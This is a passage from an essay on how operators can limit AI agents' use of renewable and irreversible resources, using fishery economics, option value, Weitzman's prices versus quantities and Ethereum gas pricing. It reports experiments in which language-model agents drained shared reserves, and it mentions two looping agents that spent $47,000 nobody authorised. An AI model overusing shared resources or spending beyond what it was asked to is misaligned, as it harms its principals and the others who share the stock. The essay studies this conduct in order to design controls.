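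That is a good trade if grant money really is worth only 1. But the algorithm sets its prices from past use, so they don't account for the project needing the grant for something else next month. At a learning rate of 0.05, each purchase raises the price of grant money by 0.03 and lowers the price of processor time by 0.06. The agent makes 42 purchases in a row, using 37.8 units of the grant and doing no useful work, before the useful task scores higher.

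The researchers prove that the prices stay bounded, which limits the damage, and the pause prevents any balance from going negative. However, both the improved guarantee and the recovery after a pause depend on a void action that refills every resource. A fixed grant never refills, so adding one to an otherwise renewable set of resources reduces the guaranteed β to zero. With ρ at 0.3, the guarantee falls back to 30%, however quickly everything else recovers. Most agents have resources that refill at different rates, a case Chiefari and colleagues leave as an open problem. If the agent in the example drew its grant below one unit, the algorithm would pause to let the balance recover and stay paused until someone topped up the grant, while all the processor time it had bought stood idle.

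## When a renewable resource stops renewing

In the algorithms above, a pause restores at least β of every resource, however little is left. An hourly token allowance works like this, because using all of it doesn't shrink the next one. But the recovery of fish and forests depends on how much remains, so heavy use reduces what grows back, and heavy enough use exhausts the stock. Whether a resource keeps renewing therefore depends on how fast it is used as well as on the kind of resource it is.

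### Fifty a round or sixty

Suppose several agents share a stock of 100 units. After each round, whatever they have left doubles, up to a maximum of 100. If they take 50 a round, the other 50 double and the stock is full again, so the agents can keep taking 50 forever. If they take 60, the remaining 40 double to only 80. Taking another 60 leaves 20, which double to 40, and in the third round the agents take all 40.

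| Total take per round | Stock at the start of each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100, 100, 100, … | Lasts forever |
| 51 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | Empty in round 6 |
| 55 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Empty in round 4 |
| 60 | 100, 80, 40 | Empty in round 3 |

Taking even one unit too many is enough to empty the stock eventually, because each missing unit would itself have doubled. The damage is hard to see at first. After three rounds, the agents that took 60 have collected 160 units, compared with 150 for those that took 50. The agents that took 60 fall behind only in the fourth round, so an agent whose job lasts three rounds collects more by emptying the stock.

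Agents that notice the mistake after one round can still correct it. With 80 units left, taking 40 holds the stock steady and taking 30 refills it. The sustainable amount is half the current stock, so a fixed limit of 50 is safe only while the stock is full. If an accident reduces the stock to 90, agents that keep taking 50 empty it in four rounds.

### Logistic regrowth and the maximum sustainable yield

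Biologists often describe regrowth with the logistic rule:

regrowth per period = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

Here *S* is the current stock, *K* is the most the environment can hold, and *r* is the growth rate when the stock is very small. Regrowth is proportional to *S* × (*K* − *S*). It is slow when the stock is small, because there is little of it to reproduce, and when the stock is near *K*, because there is little room left. Since *S* and *K* − *S* add up to *K*, their product is largest when they are equal, at half capacity. Putting *S* = *K*/2 into the formula gives *rK*/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take every period without shrinking the stock.

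With *K* = 100 and *r* = 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 10. Regrowth is 7.5 when the stock is at either 75 or 25, so a take of 7.5 is sustainable at both levels, but the stock recovers from a small drop only at the higher one. If the stock falls from 75 to 70, regrowth rises to 8.4 and the stock recovers. If it falls from 25 to 20, regrowth drops to 6.4, and continuing to take 7.5 eventually exhausts the stock. An operator who monitors only the agents' take can't tell which case applies.

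A fixed take of 10 is sustainable only when the stock is at 50 or more, and any drop below that starts a decline. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), maximum production was nevertheless the sole aim of fisheries management for a long time, partly because the model behind it was simple enough to convince administrators that fishing needed limits.

### A fishery open to everyone

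The standard economic model of fishing combines Schaefer's logistic model of fish stock growth with Gordon's account of how boat owners behave, both published in 1954. Each boat catches a fixed fraction of the fish present, so the total catch is that fraction times the number of boats times the stock. Each boat costs a fixed amount to run, and fish sell at a fixed price. Under open access, new boats join as long as fishing makes a profit. Each owner ignores that one more boat leaves fewer fish for the rest.

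FAO's *Bioeconomic Models* gives an example with a capacity of 3.5 million tonnes, a growth rate of 0.36, a price of $60 a tonne and a cost of $30,000 per boat per year. Each boat catches 0.04% of the stock a year. The formulas give the following long-run results.

| Fleet | Boats | Stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 289 | 2.38 | 275,000 | $7.8 million |
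| Maximum sustainable yield | 450 | 1.75 | 315,000 | $5.4 million |
| Open access | 578 | 1.25 | 289,000 | None |

Under open access, the fleet grows to twice the most profitable size, catches 5% more fish and makes no profit. As the fish thin out, each boat catches less, and owners stop joining once the catch only covers their costs, so the fish population survives. FAO adds that this prediction holds only if the remaining stock is above the minimum the population needs to survive.

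That protection depends on fishing being expensive. If boats cost a tenth as much, fishing would stay profitable until the stock had fallen to 125,000 tonnes, less than 4% of capacity. Software agents may be closer to the second case, because sending a request to a shared service costs almost nothing, and usually no more when the service is overloaded than when it is idle. This is an inference from the fishery model, but it suggests that operators can't rely on rising costs to stop a group of agents in time.

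### Why a sole owner might use up the stock

In 1973, Colin Clark argued that even a single owner, who faces none of the competition that causes overfishing in Gordon's model, may deplete a stock. Suppose a stock has a capacity of 100 units, a maximum growth rate of 4% and a price of $1 a unit, and catching it is free. At half capacity it yields one unit a year, worth $1. If the owner sells all 50 units and invests the money at 5%, she earns $2.50 a year. Because the stock never grows as fast as her investment, she earns more by selling every unit. As with Hotelling's mine, she keeps the stock only if it pays at least as well as the alternative.

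Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, notes that Clark's result assumes that each unit of harvest brings the same benefit. If additional units are worth less and less, selling everything at once is less attractive, and a large stock can survive even at a high discount rate. Cropper also finds that extinction can be the most profitable outcome at a low discount rate if a population shrinks once it falls below a minimum viable size. When past overuse has left such a population just above that size, it grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest. She then earns more by taking what is left, provided that fishing below the minimum is still profitable.

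An agent with a deadline resembles an owner with an extremely high discount rate. If its job ends on Friday, whatever regrows on Saturday adds nothing to its result. Giving one agent sole control of a renewable stock removes the competition, but the job still gives the agent no reason to preserve the stock beyond the deadline. A principal who needs the stock next month has to protect it some other way.

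### Four agents and one energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would preserve a renewable stock that they would need later. Each run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each copy managed one household's electricity for 24 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be.

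Each household had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which it could store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night it needed 10 kWh but could switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. A household that stored its whole surplus was still 2.75 kWh short (11 kWh across all four households) and could request the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceeded what the reserve held, every household received the same fraction of its request and bought the remainder from the grid at a high price.

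The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started half full and refilled according to the logistic rule. Heavy use and deep discharge reduced its capacity. In the prompt, each agent was told to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, that the reserve was shared, and that drawing it down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected inflow, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they had no instructions to cooperate.

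The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only the growth rate, so that demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the peak renewal, *rK*/4. They ran each model ten times in each condition. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of half its capacity, the level at which it renews fastest. A gap of 0.4 means the reserve was on average 40% below that level.

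| Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as demand didn't exceed peak renewal. This took little restraint, since a household that stored its own surplus had only 2.75 kWh left to request. When demand was higher, every model overdrew the reserve. With demand at 1.2 times peak renewal, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. GPT-5.4-mini's requests averaged only 4% above peak renewal over the first 12 rounds, yet its reserve emptied in all ten runs, around round 20 on average. An empty reserve doesn't regrow under the logistic rule, and the agents never contributed enough to restore it.

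When demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, the average reserve fell below half capacity between rounds 5 and 7. Each group of agents protected its supply early on but bought 93% to 99% of its expensive grid electricity in the second half of the run. The households bought 17 to 40 kWh from the grid in total, compared with 0.5 to 6.5 kWh when demand equalled peak renewal. The reserve also lost 4.9 to 7.2 kWh of its capacity, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 kWh at the lower demand.

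Faster renewal didn't help when demand rose with it. When the researchers raised the growth rate to 0.90 and demand to 16.2 kWh, keeping the ratio at 1.2, the gaps grew to between 0.63 and 0.72. With high reasoning effort, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but the other two models showed no significant change.

### Whether the agents could have kept the reserve

At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeded peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a round. The four households could have closed that gap by switching off about 0.46 kWh each, roughly 15% of their flexible demand. This calculation leaves out the gradual loss of capacity, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they included it. They searched for the single policy that would give the four households the best service over time, and that policy kept the reserve at or above half capacity in all four conditions in the table.

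They also calculated what would happen if each household cared only about its own service. These selfish households still preserved the reserve if they gave each round 95% as much weight as the one before. At 90%, they ran it down, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, close to what the models produced. The difference between the two weights compounds over time, so service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of its value in the first case and 35% in the second.

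The agents therefore behaved much like the impatient owners in Clark's argument, and selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers don't claim that the models actually discount the future at 10% a round. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews or a failure to coordinate could lead to the same outcome.

The experiment also covers only one prompt, groups of four identical agents and three models, two of them lightweight, and it doesn't test any remedy. The calculated benchmarks assume an endless future and households that stick to one fixed policy, but the runs stopped after 24 rounds. The researchers made the battery refill fastest when half full, which real batteries don't do, so that it would behave like a fishery. The results therefore apply more to shared renewable stocks in general than to electricity.

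### What talking and rules changed

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported earlier experiments in which agents could talk. It introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, as in the example above, and the population collapses if fewer than five tons remain. The agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and then discuss it. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river but use the same arithmetic.

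Most of the 15 models failed, many of them in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. These models are now long out of date, so the comparisons within the study are more useful than the survival rates:

- Among the four best models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% relative to those that could.
- When a selfish newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.
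- When the researchers told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, groups lasted four months longer on average.

The third change is described as a moral prompt because it encouraged agents to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. But it also gave them the sustainable amount, which most models were bad at working out, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning and how much from knowing that amount.

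Later studies changed how the groups organised themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents elect a leader who proposed a harvesting policy, saw everyone's true catch and reported on it. Survival time rose by 129%, even though each agent still decided its own catch. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that couldn't communicate. Each agent was told to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then take the share that matched its assigned role. The total harvest was 400, compared with 207 when agents instead tried to predict one another's actions.

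Friendlier prompts were less dependable. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told agents to regard one another favourably or unfavourably. Groups with positive relations generally managed the lake better than groups with negative ones. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, positive ones improved some models' results and worsened others'.

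Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, went further and let the agents make binding laws, which they wrote as short computer programs and voted on. Each of the five agents needed seven fish a round and dropped out permanently if it ran short and had no savings. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs in each condition, and counted how often a group lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

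| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end (need: 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, although the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They made no clear difference once the lake shrank. In the middle case, the lake could supply exactly what the agents needed over the whole run, but only if they saved the early surplus, and few groups did.

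In the harshest case, fishing could not feed all five agents, so the group needed either outside supplies or fewer members. Agents often proposed laws that removed someone but rarely passed them. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning produced the same success rate, but all 11 groups that succeeded this way removed members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised success to 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

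Communication and rules can help agents stay within a sustainable limit, but they work much less well when demand exceeds what the resource can supply. An operator who expects scarcity probably has to reduce demand or set aside a reserve beforehand rather than leave the agents to negotiate.

### A ceiling on everyone's use together

An operator can reasonably set looser limits on renewable resources than on irreplaceable ones, but only while total use stays below the rate at which the resource recovers. Above that rate, agents are using up the stock. A looser rule therefore needs a ceiling on total use, set at or below the regrowth expected from the current stock, so that it falls when the stock falls. In the doubling example, the ceiling is 50 when the stock is full and 40 when the stock is at 80, or below 40 if the stock is to recover. This conclusion comes from the fishery models and the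 experiments above, none of which tested such a ceiling on deployed agents.

The ceiling has to cover all agents together. Five agents can each take ten units from the lake every month. If a sixth joins with the same individual limit, they take 60 units a month and the lake is empty in the third month, although no agent has broken a rule. AI systems are prone to this problem because an agent can often start further agents. The coordinator's budget in Ye and Tan's scheme would avoid it if the operator set the total at the regrowth rate and required new sub-agents to share that total.

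Counting everyone is easiest when one organisation runs all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes that situation from two others: several organisations deploying agents under agreed rules, and agents meeting on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. An operator can enforce a ceiling on everyone in the first situation but has to negotiate one in the second. On the open internet it can limit only its own agents, which may leave more for others to take.

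*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a computing version of this problem. Many assistants, each working for a different user, share a service that limits its request rate. Each can help its own user by sending more requests, but if too many do, the service slows down for everyone. Unlike a fish stock, the service's capacity returns as soon as the requests stop, so the usual harm is delay rather than lasting loss.

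Retries can make that harm worse. *HiveMind* (2026) explains that when several agents share one access key and hit its limit, retrying independently can add to the load just when the service is refusing requests. Its scheduling system sends all requests through one scheduler, which controls retries and runs fewer requests at once after errors. A shared counter alone could still keep the agents within the limit, but they might waste much of the allowance on failed attempts.

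### When nobody knows the regrowth rate

The obvious objection to such a ceiling is that operators often don't know how fast a resource recovers. Providers set the refill rates for token allowances and other quotas and usually publish them, so the problem is more serious for resources such as ageing hardware or the patience of human reviewers, whose recovery nobody has measured.

Fisheries managers face the same difficulty. In an example with 12 years of invented data, FAO's *Bioeconomic Models* estimates a maximum sustainable yield of 36 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 41. If the true figure is 36, a ceiling of 32 gives up four tonnes a year, but a steady catch of 41 eventually destroys the stock. Likewise, in the doubling example, taking 45 instead of 50 gives up five units a round, but taking 55 empties the stock in the fourth round. When recovery depends on what is left,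 an operator who is unsure of the sustainable yield should therefore start near the low end of the plausible range and raise the ceiling only if the stock keeps recovering.

A ceiling based on the average rate can also be too high. In Faulkner and colleagues' version of the lake, the remaining fish multiply each round by a random factor between 1 and 3, so they double on average. If agents take 50 from a full lake of 100, a factor of 1 leaves the stock at 50, while a factor of 3 only brings it back to 100 because the lake can't hold more. The expected stock is therefore 87.5, not 100. Taking a third of the current stock is safer, because a full lake then refills completely three times out of four, and the catch shrinks automatically after a bad round.

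Uncertainty may also lead users to take more. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people overused a shared resource more when they were unsure how much there was. Showing agents the current stock might therefore help, but it isn't enough, since the agents in the energy experiment could see the reserve and its expected inflow and still drained it.

The operator should also watch the stock rather than wait for service to suffer. With Grok-4.3 at a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below half capacity around round 5 but didn't run out until round 14 on average. An operator who acted on this early drop would have had several rounds to cut use. By the time shortages appeared, there would have been little left to save.

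Such caution has no benefit for perishable capacity such as idle processor-hours. The operator therefore needs to find out whether current use reduces later recovery before choosing a cautious ceiling. Finding this out is often easier than measuring the exact rate.

### When a surcharge moves the problem

A lighter rule for renewables can also cause the overuse that makes them run out. Suppose five agents each need 12 units of processing a round. Each takes eight from the shared stock that doubles and pays for the other four with grant credits. Together they take 40 units from the stock, which is sustainable. The operator then adds a surcharge to the credits because spent credits won't come back, and the agents respond by taking all 12 units from the stock. They now take 60 units a round, so the stock is empty in the third round, and afterwards they have to buy everything with credits.

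| Rule | Shared stock | Credits used in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No surcharge | Lasts | 200 |
| Surcharge on credits only | Empty in round 3 | 440 |
| Surcharge, with a ceiling of 50 on the shared stock | Lasts | 100 |

The surcharge, which was meant to save credits, halves their use when there is a ceiling but more than doubles it when there is none. The example assumes that the agents need the same amount of processing regardless of the surcharge. If the surcharge led them to drop less valuable work, they would use fewer credits after the collapse, but the shared stock would still be gone.

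The energy experiment had a similar cost structure. The reserve was renewable and free to use, and the alternative was expensive grid electricity. The agents relied on the reserve until it failed and then bought from the grid anyway. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't vary the grid's price, so their results don't show how much more the agents would have drawn from the reserve if the alternative had cost more.

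## Whether to charge more for irreversible use, cap it or forbid it

The operator in the last example put a surcharge on grant credits because spent credits won't come back, but that reason is incomplete. A shadow price already charges the agent for every later use of a credit that the operator can foresee, so a surcharge needs a separate justification. The usual one is that the operator may be wrong about what the credits are for.

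### The argument for a higher bar

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The agent's instructions may be wrong, or the agent may misread them.
2. Somebody may discover the mistake later.
3. Discovering it won't bring back what the agent has used up.
4. A renewable resource recovers, so the same mistake costs less there.
5. Irreversible use should therefore have to clear a higher bar than renewable use.

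The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody told the two looping agents to spend $47,000. But it applies to every kind of resource. An agent with bad instructions wastes idle processor-hours as readily as grant money, so the case for treating depletable and renewable resources differently has to rest on the other premises.

Suppose an agent is about to spend $500 of irreplaceable credits on a training run. There is a 10% chance that the instructions contain a mistake that makes the run worthless, and a 60% chance that somebody would notice such a mistake if the agent waited a week. Waiting saves $30 on average (10% × 60% × $500). If nobody checks the instructions, waiting saves nothing, however likely the mistake is. More generally, the forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that delay can beat acting now only if one expects to decide with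 better information later, or expects the action itself to become more worthwhile.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information the firm would gain by waiting. The agent should therefore start the run now if a week's delay would do more than $30 of harm.

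The third premise is true only to a degree. The forum essay places effects on a scale of reversibility, based on how much an effect would fade by itself and how much somebody could undo it. If the funder would replace half of any credits lost to an honest mistake, waiting saves $15 instead of $30.

The fourth premise holds for an idle processor, whose hours would have gone to waste anyway. It is weaker for a monthly token allowance, because an agent that wastes it all on the second day has none left for the next four weeks. It fails for a shared stock that agents use faster than it regrows.

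So the argument supports a surcharge that varies from case to case. The surcharge falls to zero if a mistake is very unlikely, if nobody would find the mistake in time, or if a replacement is cheap.

### What waiting to learn is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible decision in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible land development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average makes irreversible decisions more often than is best, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. The averages leave out the chance to change course once the facts are known. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, which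 an OECD chapter defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose an agent has one unit of a stock that nobody will refill. Its known use yields 10 now or 9 next month. Next month there may also be another use, which is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 20.

In this example, a unit kept for later has two possible uses. One is worth 9, and the other is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. If nobody learns which before the agent has to choose, the agent does best to pick the uncertain use, which is worth 10 on average, so keeping the unit is worth the same as using it today. If the principal learns first, the agent gets 20 half the time and 9 the other half, so keeping the unit is worth 14.5 on average. The right charge for using the unit today then rises by 4.5, from 10 to 14.5. If the principal has only a 40% chance of learning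 in time, the surcharge is 40% of 4.5, or 1.8.

A unit that returns next month carries no such surcharge. The agent can use it today and still have it when the answer arrives.

Being able to buy a replacement makes nearly as much difference. Suppose the principal can buy another unit next month for 12. The agent can then put its own unit to a use worth 10 today, and the principal buys a second one only if the other use turns out to be worth 20. This yields 14 on average, only 0.5 less than waiting, so most of the surcharge disappears.

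### Learning by spending

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But an agent often has to use up something to learn anything. Suppose it has five units of the kind above and can find out what the other use is worth only by using one in a trial that yields nothing itself. The remaining four are then worth either 80 or 36, an average of 58, whereas using all five straight away yields 50. Here the irreversible use of one unit produces the information, so a ban would leave the principal without that information and 8 worse off.

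Agents do much of their work by trying things, so a surcharge that makes sense for a large final purchase may be too high for a small test that shows whether to make the purchase.

Later economists also asked whether the preference for waiting still holds when the decision is how much to use rather than whether to use any. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A principal who badly needs results this month may be in that position.

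### When delay is irreversible too

An agent can spend a saved credit later, but by then the opportunity to use it may be gone. Suppose an agent could pay $20 to renew a web address that expires tonight. If it doesn't, and somebody else registers the address, the principal keeps the $20 but may have lost the address for good.

The numerical example changes in the same way if the known job is worth 12 now and nothing next month. Keeping the unit is then worth only 10, because the agent has no job to fall back on if the other use proves worthless. Learning adds nothing either. The agent should do the job now, even though it can never recover the unit. An operator who kept the earlier charge of 14.5 would make the agent give up a job worth 12 to keep a unit worth 10.

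Economists speak of opposed irreversibilities when acting and waiting each permanently close off an option. The OECD chapter gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A policy that protects the fish may make the money invested in boats unrecoverable, so either choice can cause an irreversible loss. Irreversibility then doesn't automatically favour delay, and the operator has to compare the two losses. A rule based only on what the agent spends omits the loss from waiting, because the accounts don't record missed opportunities.

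### A charge or a cap

A surcharge sets a price and lets the agent decide how much to use, while a cap sets the amount. An operator who knew exactly what each unit was worth, now and later, could get the same result with either. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the person in charge doesn't know these values.

Weitzman's model has a planner controlling a firm's output. Applied to an agent, the planner is the operator, who is unsure how much the agent's work benefits from each further unit. The advantage of a charge over a cap is then approximately

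σ² × (*b* − *d*) / (2*b*²)

Here σ² is the variance of the operator's error in estimating the benefit of one more unit, *b* is how fast that benefit falls as the agent uses more, and *d* is how fast the damage from each further unit rises. A charge is better than a cap if *b* is larger than *d*, and worse if *b* is smaller.

Suppose the benefit of one more unit, after the agent has used *q* units, is equally likely to be 22 − *q* or 18 − *q*, so it averages 20 − *q*. Only the agent knows which it is. A charge of 10 per unit and a cap of 10 units are both right on average. The table shows how much each loses compared with what a perfectly informed operator could achieve.

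| Damage from one more unit | Best amount to use | Use under a charge of 10 | Loss from the charge | Loss from a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 8 or 12 | 8 or 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 at the tenth unit, rising by 4 with each further unit | 9.6 or 10.4 | 8 or 12 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

If every unit does the same damage, the charge is all the information the agent needs to adjust its use to the value of its work. But if the damage from each extra unit rises steeply, the charge matches that damage only at ten units. An agent with valuable work will then go on to use 12, where an extra unit does far more damage than the charge covers.

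Permanence alone therefore doesn't determine whether to use a charge or a cap. A charge suits credits that the principal can replace at a fixed price, because each one the agent spends does about the same damage. A cap suits the last few credits that would pay for restoring a crashed system, because losing one too many could be disastrous. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few, so ordering the right number is better.

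He adds that a badly chosen price can be disastrous far more often than a badly chosen quantity. One reason is that some users respond very sharply to price. If every extra attempt at a problem is worth about 10.1 to an agent, it will use the whole stock at a charge of 10 and nothing at a charge of 10.2. An operator who knows little about how an agent will respond to a charge has good reason to start with a cap.

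The case for a charge is stronger when many agents are doing unrelated work. Equal caps allow as much use for trivial work as for urgent work, whereas a single charge makes agents cut back on trivial work and lets them continue urgent work. Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of independent producers. He also mentions a two-tier price. An operator could use this as a compromise, setting a moderate charge up to some level of use and a much higher one beyond it.

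Weitzman later reached a different result for fisheries. According to Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), he found that a tax beats tradable quotas when nobody knows how well the fish will reproduce, because the tax can ensure that a chosen number are left to breed. This seems to conflict with capping the use of shared renewable stocks, but the tax works partly because fish cost more to catch as they become scarce. Requests to a shared computing service don't cost more as the stock falls, so an operator who wanted the same effect would have to raise the charge.

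If the operator chooses a cap, it must also decide whether unused amounts carry over. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests letting firms save pollution permits for later when the pollutant builds up over time. By the same reasoning, an agent should be able to carry over unused credits from a grant, since using a credit reduces the stock by the same amount in March or April. Carrying over unused hours on a shared server makes less sense, because the unused server time is gone and everyone might claim their saved hours at once.

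### Asking a person first

An agent can learn by asking a human reviewer for approval instead of waiting. The reviewer may know that the project has changed or that another team needs the credits.

Suppose a review costs $4, 2% of requests are mistakes, and the reviewer catches three-quarters of those. Review then saves an average of 1.5% of the purchase amount when payments are irreversible, so it is worthwhile for purchases above about $267. If the principal could get 90% of a mistaken payment refunded, that threshold would rise to about $2,667. The operator can therefore reasonably ask for approval of much smaller purchases when there is no refund. Any losses from the delay would raise both thresholds.

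### Why a complete ban fails

A ban on all irreversible use would stop nearly everything an agent does. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. An agent uses electricity whenever it runs, and some of that electricity probably comes from burning fuel, which can't be reversed. Even stopping to ask permission takes some of the principal's time, which can't be recovered.

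A small free allowance removes most of this difficulty. If an agent may use up to $5 of irreplaceable credits a day without a surcharge or approval, it can do ordinary work, and the operator knows that it can lose at most $5 a day this way. The allowance has to cover the total used by the agent and any agents it starts. If the rule instead exempts any single purchase under $1, an agent can spend $495 by making 500 purchases at 99 cents each.

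An allowance in money still doesn't protect the only copy of a dataset, since deleting it costs almost nothing. For actions like this, a ban makes sense, and it is often cheap. The agent can usually copy the data first, which uses some renewable storage and makes the deletion reversible. A ban is much more expensive when the agent has no reversible way to do the same job, and approval is then probably the better rule. (A designer can also build a penalty for lost options into the agent's reward, which is a separate approach.)

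### How Ethereum charges for permanence

Ethereum already charges more for use that lasts. It is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers, called nodes, each keep and update. People use it to send money and run small programs called smart contracts, and they pay for every operation in gas, a unit of computational effort. Some operations occupy the nodes only during the calculation, while others add to the state, the record of accounts, programs and stored data that full nodes have to hold from then on.

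In *Multidimensional gas pricing* (2024), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin breaks down the gas used by one of his own transactions. Reading and writing storage took 16,500 of the 47,085 gas. Fixed costs, data and a log entry took most of the rest, leaving 5,880 for other computation.

An Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam would widen the gap. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), one of Ethereum's formal improvement proposals, lists the current and planned charges and describes the new figures as preliminary.

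| Operation | Gas now | Gas planned |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a value in a new slot | 20,000 | 97,920 |
| Creating an account from a smart contract | 25,000 | 183,600 |
| Storing one byte of program code | 200 | 1,530 |
| Reading a stored value for the first time in a transaction | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Arithmetic and other computation | Varies by operation | Unchanged |

The new charges are not yet in force on the main network, where a new slot still costs 20,000 gas. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that the charges have been live on one test network since October 6 and should reach a second on December 15. As of December 1, developers had set no date for the main network.

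The charge is increasing because of how much state has accumulated. Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8037*, put it at about 340 gibibytes (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte each) in one widely used type of node in May 2025. They expect nodes to slow down once the state passes 650 GiB. When Ethereum raised the gas limit for each block of transactions from 30 million to 36 million, the median amount of new state per day doubled, from about 102 to 205 mebibytes (MiB). They project that the state would grow by 197 GiB a year at a limit of 100 million.

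### Why permanent storage got a price and computation got a cap

Buterin argues for a hard cap on temporary use, such as computation, and a price on permanent use, such as state growth. Too much computation in a single block can overwhelm the nodes, so each block needs a maximum. State growth does harm only when it is sustained over a long time, so one unusually large block hardly matters. He therefore suggests a floating price that keeps average state growth on target, with no limit per block.

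This fits Weitzman's result. Within one block, each additional stored byte does about as much damage as the one before, whereas the damage from more computation rises steeply near the hardware's limit. *Gas Fees on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) adds that a network failure caused by overloaded hardware seems harder to reverse than a badly chosen price, which developers could adjust.

Category Labs, a blockchain company, found that daily state growth on Base, a separate network that also charges in gas, ranged from 354 megabytes at the 1st percentile to 3.1 gigabytes at the 99th. One smart contract accounted for 0.03% of the network's transactions in 2025 but 12.2% of its state growth, about 53 gigabytes. A limit on each block does little to control this growth, because the data left by earlier blocks doesn't count towards it. An hourly limit on an agent that fills permanent storage would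 have the same weakness.

### What happens if the price is wrong

A contributor to the design discussion of *EIP-8037* notes that a price alone can't guarantee any particular rate of state growth, because nobody knows how strongly users will respond to a higher charge. The planned charge of 1,530 gas per byte assumes a block limit of 150 million gas, with new state taking up half of it. If users behave as expected, this allows about 49,000 bytes of new state per block, or 120 GiB a year.

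*EIP-8372* (Elowsson, 2026) describes what happens if users want more or less storage than the upgrade assumes. The upgrade would meter storage and computation separately but set one fee level for both, based on whichever meter is fuller. If users want less storage, the network grows by less than it safely could. If they want more, the storage meter fills first, and the network does less computation than it could. Elowsson proposes adjusting the fixed price and the storage limit together, based on how users respond to the upgrade. But if the new figures are also wrong, correcting them takes another upgrade of the whole network.

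An alternative, the Robust Incentives Group's *EIP-8075*, would let the storage price move gradually with demand to hold storage growth at 250 MiB a day. It sets a long-run target for quantity and uses the price to reach it. The group estimates that this would allow 50% to 300% more of all other activity per block than a higher storage charge alone.

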